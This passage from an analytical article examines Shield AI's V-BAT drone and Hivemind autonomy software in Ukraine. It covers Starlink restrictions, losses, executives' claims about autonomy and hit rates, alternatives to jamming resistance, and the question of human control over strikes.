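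V-BAT may well be able to fly without a link. Janes reported that Hivemind is meant to help it finish its mission and return to base when communications fail. Onboard autonomy can save the aircraft and its recording, but finding a target in time for someone to hit it usually still requires a working link. If the aircraft has to carry its pictures home from 80 kilometres away, the crew gets them at least an hour late, and a mobile launcher may have left by then.

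The link also gives V-BAT's competitors a cheaper way to deal with jamming. Ukrspecsystems, the Ukrainian maker of the Shark reconnaissance drone, added Starlink in 2026. The company said satellite links can keep working when GPS and standard radio fail (Hubina and Khrystoforov, 2026, *Ukrainian-made Shark reconnaissance drone now compatible with Starlink*). With live video, a pilot can steer by roads and rivers, at least in daylight and clear weather. The operators' satisfaction with V-BAT therefore comes partly from a satellite connection that other drones can also have.

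Starlink is also restricted across the Russian border. The Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026) reports that the former Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in August he had made little headway in persuading Musk to allow its use there. This seems to conflict with headlines about V-BAT gathering intelligence "inside Russia". The aircraft may observe Russian territory from outside the border, which would fit the operator's remark about seeing targets from far away. It may also use another link inside Russia, or the headline writers may have counted occupied Crimea as Russia.

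### The speed limit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starlink connections in flight because of a speed limit on Starshield, the military version of the service. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) attributed the limit to a White House order, citing two American officials and a Western one. Washington and Kyiv were at odds at the time over strikes on Russian refineries.

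The terminals had previously worked at up to about 470 km/h. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*, the limit fell to 60 km/h at 1:43 a.m. and rose to 161 km/h at 8:13 that evening. Normal service returned on 24 October. A drone exceeding the limit kept its connection for two or three minutes before losing it, which is why units at first reported many different thresholds.

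No report seems to name V-BAT among the affected drones, but its speed suggests how it would have fared. An older version cruised at 45 knots (83 kilometres an hour) and could reach 90 knots (167 kilometres an hour), according to TWZ's *The Crazy V-Bat Vertical Takeoff And Landing Drone*. If the current version is similar, a cruising V-BAT would have been too fast for Starshield during the first 18 and a half hours and comfortably slow enough afterwards, except at full speed. Even on the first day, a headwind of 25 kilometres an hour would have brought its cruising ground speed below 60 kilometres an hour.

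This assumes that V-BAT used a Starshield account, which is likely if it used Starlink at all. Kirill Lyukov, head of a Ukrainian charity's drone department, said in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) that ordinary terminals had already been losing their connections above about 70 kilometres an hour. SpaceX had introduced that restriction after blocking Russian users and lifted it only for special military accounts. A V-BAT on an ordinary account would have lost its link at normal cruising speed.

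NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps cancelled some drone missions near Huliaipole because of the Starlink interruption, and UNITED24 Media reported a significant drop in successful strikes. V-BAT finds targets for other weapons to hit, so these disruptions would have reduced its value even if its own link had held. Onboard navigation did not help against this sort of interruption, which an ally caused without any jamming.

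### Losses, complaints and the Navy accident

No public figure exists for the number of V-BATs lost in Ukraine, but some losses are likely after two years. Mathews gave V-BAT's ceiling as 18,000 feet, about 5.5 kilometres, and the Buk air-defence systems it is used to hunt can shoot far higher. Russia also uses small interceptor drones against Ukrainian aircraft, and resistance to jamming protects against neither missiles nor interceptors. Militarnyi illustrated its Starlink article with a frame from a Russian video of an interceptor targeting a Ukrainian Hornet fitted with a Starlink terminal.

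Nobody can calculate V-BAT's cost per target without a loss figure, but the company's own numbers give a rough ceiling for 2025. If Ukraine had lost all 16 aircraft that year, the cost would have been $16 million for 200 targets, or $80,000 per target. That would be a good price for finding a Buk launcher but not for finding a truck. The estimate excludes crews, support and the weapons needed to hit the targets.

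There are also no published complaints from Ukrainian operators, but this is weaker evidence of good performance than it might seem. Soldiers complained about Skydio's early drones after hundreds had reached the front, whereas only a few units have flown V-BAT, often with Shield AI's staff beside them. Most of the Ukrainian praise was made public by the company. There seems to be no public, independent assessment of how often V-BAT finished its missions, how accurate its coordinates were and how many aircraft came back.

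The best-documented failure of these years happened in a US Navy test in 2024. A V-BAT tipped over, and a sailor who rushed to catch it grabbed the propeller and lost the tips of three fingers. All V-BATs, including those on operations, stayed grounded for two weeks during the investigation. It is unclear whether this affected any flights in Ukraine. Customers delayed purchases, and Shield AI blamed the accident for a $100 million shortfall in revenue.

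Ryan, who was chief executive at the time, told Mathews that "through a Swiss cheese situation, a person lost their fingertips", meaning that several small failures had lined up. He called the first press report of the accident "sensationalized" and denied that the company had deeper safety problems. The Navy's investigators found that some of the failures were Shield AI's, because its briefing papers lacked sufficient emergency instructions and its training for a tip-over included no practical exercises. The company has since put a warning on the duct and added hands-on training, and V-BAT can now take off and land with nobody beside it.

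## What Tseng argues the war shows about autonomy, 2025 to 2026

Ryan Tseng gave his fullest account of what the war means for other armed forces in the June 2025 interview at CSIS. He did not lay it out as a formal argument, and parts of it came in reply to questions about something else, but it runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: In large parts of the world, a military aircraft cannot count on GPS or on its datalink.

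Premise 2: A system that doesn't work in Ukraine probably won't work anywhere else, because it will meet jamming there too.

Premise 3: An aircraft that doesn't know where it is can do little else, so a replacement for GPS has to come first.

Premise 4: The lack of that replacement is almost the only thing holding back large teams of machines that coordinate with each other.

Tseng concludes that armed forces should fix navigation first, then field those teams, and eventually have "hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal".

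The conclusion describes an enormous market for Hivemind, and Shield AI was raising another $2.5 billion from investors in November 2026.

### What carries over from Ukraine

Premise 1 has the most evidence behind it, including the failures in Ukraine and a four-day trial in Alaska where five companies flew prototypes against simulated electronic warfare. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that the prototypes struggled at first to hold targets and follow their routes, partly because of jamming and partly because the technology was immature.

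Premise 2 is mostly right as Ryan worded it, but a drone's failure in Ukraine is much stronger evidence of how it would do elsewhere than its success is. If jamming defeats a drone in Ukraine, another enemy with jammers will probably defeat it too. But a drone that succeeds in Ukraine may not suit another war. An FPV drone with a range of 20 kilometres is very useful in trench warfare but cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. An aircraft that finds its position by matching fields and roads to a map cannot navigate that way over the open Pacific.

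Ryan accepts this. He told CSIS that people were right to warn against learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine, and that nobody can take what happens there "wholesale" and expect it to translate to other theatres. Brandon is less cautious. He told Military Embedded Systems that Ukraine and Iran have essentially the same electronic warfare environment, despite tactical differences. In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, an August 2026 interview, Brandon Tseng (2026) recommended that Taiwan and the United States test every weapon they buy under jamming or require a battlefield record in Ukraine. The test is sensible, but the alternative would let a weapon qualify for a war at sea based on its record over land.

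Some Ukrainian equipment does transfer to the Pacific. In June 2026, American special forces used a Magura, a Ukrainian drone boat, to sink a target ship off the Philippines, according to *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* (Livingstone, 2026). But a boat built for the Black Sea needs less adapting to the Pacific than an aircraft that navigates by landmarks.

### From one aircraft to a team

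Tseng has not always put navigation first. While he was still chief executive, Dallas Innovates' *The Last Word* quoted him as calling intelligent, swarming aircraft the key to deterrence and saying that "the technology is ready". By June 2025 he was telling CSIS that much of the work on autonomy had to go into getting back to "table stakes", meaning an aircraft that knows where it is. By "ready" he may have meant ready to demonstrate, since he still said swarms were technologically possible, but a military customer could easily have taken the remark to mean more.

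His interviewer, Gregory Allen, brought up the Chinese light shows in which thousands of drones form pictures in the sky. These work because GPS gives every drone its position to within a few metres, so each one can fly its own list of points and ignore the others. Now suppose two drones without GPS each know their position to within 100 metres, which is plenty for finding a town. If their errors are independent, the error in their position relative to each other is about

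100 × √2 ≈ 141 metres,

far too much for flying in formation or attacking one vehicle from two sides. To do that they have to see each other or talk by radio. Allen described the real problem as a hundred drones that can barely communicate and still have to work as a team by watching one another. So a GPS replacement good enough for a reconnaissance flight does not by itself make teams possible, and premise 4 is too strong.

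Shield AI's own trials support the same conclusion. In Spain, V-BAT flew with several Hornets, interceptor drones made by the Dutch start-up Destinus. V-BAT found targets and relayed messages while Hivemind timed the Hornets' approach from different directions. According to Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind*, the engineers first had to install new radios and datalinks between the aircraft. The team therefore relied on the kind of connection that, under premise 1, nobody can count on.

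Other teams were also still at the trial stage in 2026. In May, Shield AI (2026) announced that Hivemind would fly groups of LUCAS, a cheap American one-way attack drone, with a single-operator demonstration planned for the autumn. In August, TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* reported a first swarming test on water in Taiwan, in which the boats identified and escorted a vessel.

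### Software updates in a day

Tseng also drew a lesson about the speed of software updates from V-BAT's wrong-way flight, which his engineers corrected with a software change in 24 hours. He told CSIS that some American programmes need most of a year to change flight software, and he attributed this to how much risk they accept, which he called their "risk rheostat". Ukrainians under attack accept updates that a peacetime air force would refuse. He knew of nobody in the industry who truly practised going from a software update to combat in a day or two, and he doubted that a force that had never rehearsed this could do it in an emergency.

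Tseng's proposed standard has three parts. The software must do the mission well (performance), be airworthy and secure against hackers (assurance), and arrive in time to be useful (speed). He wants the whole cycle to take 24 hours and admits that much work remains.

The hard part is showing that an update is reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one flight in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 flights in a row without a failure. If each lasts an hour, one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 125 days. A thousand computers could simulate the same flights in three hours. That speed is the strongest argument for Ryan's goal, but a simulation reveals only the failures that its designers thought to include. Shield AI's engineers expected to lose GPS at 200 feet, and they could have simulated that ten thousand times without discovering what happens when the aircraft loses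 GPS at two feet.

A common compromise is to certify the software that keeps the aircraft safe and leave it unchanged, while letting engineers change the mission software freely. That would not have helped here, because the fault was in navigation. A V-BAT crash in a field costs about $1 million and probably hurts nobody, so a 24-hour rule that makes sense for V-BAT could be reckless for a crewed aircraft.

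Testing restrictions add to the delays from certification. American programmes need approval to run any test that interferes with GPS or communications, Albon reported, and the Defense Department, the aviation regulator and the communications regulator each have their own rules. Most small companies have nowhere to test under jamming. Ryan also blamed the industry for having brilliant PhDs build each project from scratch, without the kind of shared tools that phone app developers have.

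Shield AI said that Hivemind had cut Honeywell Aerospace's time to autonomous flight from 54 weeks to six (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). Brandon said that two engineers can now get Hivemind flying on a one-way attack drone in under two weeks, compared with three years for the F-16. But these figures measure the time to a new aircraft's first autonomous flights, not the time to get a changed version into combat. The V-BAT repair still seems to be the only public example of Shield AI doing that within days.

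### A million and a half drones

Tseng agrees with the common view that future wars will use far more drones, but he doesn't think numbers are enough. Allen told him that Ukraine aimed to build well over a million and a half drones a year. Tseng replied that the front lines still hardly moved and neither side was winning, and asked how anyone could send so many drones "and not get effect".

Allen pointed out that Russia had more than a million dead and wounded and that Ukraine had not fallen. "That's an effect," he said. Tseng called this "absolutely fair" and narrowed his claim, arguing that drones fall short of their intended effect because armies often don't know where to send them or what they hit.

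He was right to back down. A static front line is a poor measure of failure for the defending side, and drones are a large part of why the line is static, because troops who gather for an attack are easy to spot and hit. Thomas (2026) reported former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's figure that drones carry out over 95% of battlefield strikes. That figure is weak evidence of who is winning, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that drones achieve nothing.

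The narrower claim is much better. Near the front, an FPV pilot can use the drone's own camera to look for a target. Brandon put the useful range of Ukraine's home-made tactical drones at roughly 30 kilometres. Further back, someone usually has to find the target first, and it may move. He compared the problem to the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States controlled the air over Iraq but still struggled to find mobile Scud launchers.

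Even deep behind the front, the need for a drone like V-BAT depends on the target. Ukraine also makes long-range attack drones such as the Zozulya, which can fly 1,600 kilometres according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). An oil refinery doesn't move, so a week-old satellite photograph is enough to locate it. Reconnaissance drones matter most for targets that can move, such as the launchers, radars and vehicles V-BAT looks for. But a fleet of about 16 V-BATs can direct only a tiny fraction of a million and a half drones.

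### The 75% claim

In June 2026 Tseng told Trimble, of Aviation Week, that munitions assisted by Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts, whereas jamming had cut the hit rate of GPS-guided munitions to less than 5%. But his quoted words were "The best autonomous weapons right now have Pks north of 75%", which is a different claim. A Pk is a probability of kill, which is stricter than a hit rate because a weapon can hit a tank without destroying it. The best autonomous weapons also presumably do better than the average weapon with Hivemind on board.

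The article describes the weapons in Ukraine only as a wide range of loitering munitions. It names no other conflict and doesn't give the number of shots, which affects how precisely a hit rate can be estimated. Three hits in four shots is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 95%. With 75 hits in 100 shots, the plausible range is 66% to 82%.

It is also unclear which munitions the success rate includes. If crews launch 100 munitions, the enemy brings down 40 on the way, and 45 of the other 60 hit, the success rate is 75% for munitions that arrive and 45% for all munitions launched. Hits are also hard to confirm, because a weapon flying without communications cannot send back its last pictures. Another aircraft has to watch, and a miss that nobody sees may never be counted.

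The combat record behind the number can cover nine months at most, because the munition that Rozouvan described, the first from another company in Ukraine due to carry Hivemind, was still in testing in September 2025. UATV's *Shield AI to Integrate AI Pilot into Ukrainian Drones* described similar work on Ukrainian-made drones through Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster. The earlier combat record of LUCAS can't support the claim, because TWZ reported that the drone had already proved itself in combat when the Pentagon chose Hivemind for it.

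The comparison with GPS-guided munitions favors Hivemind. A GPS-guided rocket flies to a set of coordinates and cannot detect what is there. A loitering munition can search for its target with a camera, so it should do better under jamming even with a human pilot. A fair test would compare the same munition with and without Hivemind against similar targets. The nearest substitute is a set of 2024 figures for FPV drones that a Ukrainian official gave to Reuters, which The Christian Science Monitor carried in *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*.

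| Weapon | Success rate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS-guided munitions under jamming | Under 5% | Ryan, 2026 |
| FPV drones with new pilots | As low as 10% | Ukrainian official, 2024 |
| FPV drones in most units | 30% to 50% | Ukrainian official, 2024 |
| FPV drones with AI guidance | About 80%, as a prediction | Ukrainian official, 2024 |
| "The best autonomous weapons" | Over 75% | Ryan, 2026 |

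Autonomy makes weapons at least 15 times better than Tseng's baseline and 1.5 to 2.5 times better than most FPV units. The smaller figure is still a big improvement, and it is more believable.

The official's prediction was about AI guidance in general, which Ukrainian companies were already selling. One of them, NORDA Dynamics, sells software that lets the pilot pick a target on the drone's camera, after which the drone flies the last stretch alone. Autonomy is useful there because a jammer that protects a tank is strongest near the tank. NORDA had sold more than 15,000 copies by November 2024, but that was under 0.4% of the four million drones Ukraine said it could build in a year. The company could confirm three destroyed tanks and many strikes on logistics, and its chief operating officer said jamming often prevented visual confirmation.

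Guidance like this can pay for itself quickly. Suppose an FPV drone costs $500 and hits half the time, or $1,000 per hit. If software raises the hit rate to 80%, it is worth up to $300 a drone. If the original hit rate is 30%, the limit is about $830. Hivemind does more than NORDA's product, since it can replan the route and avoid threats before the target comes into view. The case for its higher price depends on flights where the pilot loses contact early. For an attack a few kilometres away, the cheaper software may be enough.

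### Other ways around jamming

Ukraine's most popular way to protect short-range drones from jamming uses no AI. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture as light, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot steers by the picture, without GPS. By September 2026, these made up 70% of the drones the Ukrainian National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). This is the best evidence against Ryan's proposal to put advanced autonomy on *every* weapon.

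Cable can't replace autonomy on V-BAT. It weighs very roughly 100 grams a kilometre, so a 12-hour flight at 80 kilometres an hour would need about 96 kilograms of it, far more than the aircraft weighs. A cable also snags, and it requires one pilot per drone for the whole flight.

Jam-resistant antennas keep GPS working instead of replacing it. They combine the signals from several elements so that those coming from a jammer's direction cancel out. An antenna with eight elements can in theory cancel seven jammers. If the antenna weakens jamming a thousandfold, the signal from the earlier example's 100-watt jammer 50 kilometres away drops from 32,000 times the strength of GPS to 32 times, which an ordinary receiver can tolerate. At one kilometre the jamming is still 80,000 times as strong as GPS, and the receiver fails.

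Russia's long-range attack drones have carried such antennas for years, and their makers have kept adding elements as Ukraine added jammers. Such an antenna may well be the cheapest fix for an aircraft that stays away from jammers. But the defender can respond with more jammers, and preserving GPS does not protect the datalink.

Satellite links such as Starlink restore the datalink, but their users do not control them. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) concluded that the October restrictions exposed Kyiv's reliance on American technology.

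Russia has found a substitute in mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) described long-range attack drones that use such networks and cameras to strike Kyiv precisely. Splitting a 100-kilometre connection into ten 10-kilometre hops makes the signal in each hop a hundred times stronger at the same transmitter power, but the chain of drones has to stay in the air.

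The best argument for onboard autonomy is that all of these alternatives depend on something outside the aircraft, whether a cable, a satellite or another drone, and an enemy or an ally can take it away. An aircraft that can also navigate alone can at least keep flying while the connection is out. This makes a strong case for autonomy as a backup on expensive, long-range aircraft. Ukraine's Security Service already uses it as a backup on its Sea Baby drone boats. Livingstone reported that operators normally steer the boats by remote control and that the onboard software takes over when jamming interferes.

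### Navigating and deciding to attack

"Autonomy" can mean flying without GPS, steering into a target that a person has picked, or choosing the target. V-BAT carries no weapon in Ukraine, and its record there is good evidence for autonomous navigation. The record does not establish that software can reliably recognise a target, since a person may have spotted the Buk, and it provides no evidence about software deciding to attack.

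Ukrainian forces set much the same limit. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said that a drone can already combine target recognition with autonomous flight, but that the military won't let it attack entirely by itself because it makes too many mistakes. When the target is rare, a larger share of the vehicles it flags will be wrong. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers, and the drone's software recognises 90% of launchers but mistakes 5% of the other vehicles for launchers, it flags 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles. Almost three quarters of the flagged vehicles are then not launchers. Unlike a navigation error, which the drone can correct at its next map match, a strike on the wrong vehicle can't be undone.

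Russia may be less willing to wait. Kryzhanivska reported that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These developments put pressure on Ukraine and its suppliers to follow, though the report doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets.

Tseng appears to have said nothing in public about human control of strikes in connection with Ukraine. At CSIS, Allen mentioned both Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme that Google abandoned, and the long debate over whether AI belongs in war. He then asked where the technology stood and where it should go, and Tseng responded by describing the end state he envisions and the problem of replacing GPS.

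Others at Shield AI have been more explicit. In *AI Engineering and the Ethics of War*, general counsel Carlson (2023) wrote that the company focused on resilience to jamming, "not on automating lethality", and mainly on reconnaissance. In an article on the company's website (Shield AI, 2024), Brandon said of using lethal force, "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision."

Hivemind has since moved from reconnaissance aircraft to weapons, which makes that promise harder to keep. Shield AI reported that in the Spanish trials the decision to engage stayed with the operator, who was "on the loop", which usually means supervising the system and being able to step in. The company also says Hivemind is flying one-way attack drones in Ukraine without GPS or communications, and an operator with no connection cannot step in. For a fixed target, a person can make the decision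 before launch. For a launcher that may have driven away, Carlson suggested telling the weapon to strike only if it confirms an enemy vehicle is there, and otherwise to abort. The software would then decide whether the vehicle it finds meets the rule a person set.
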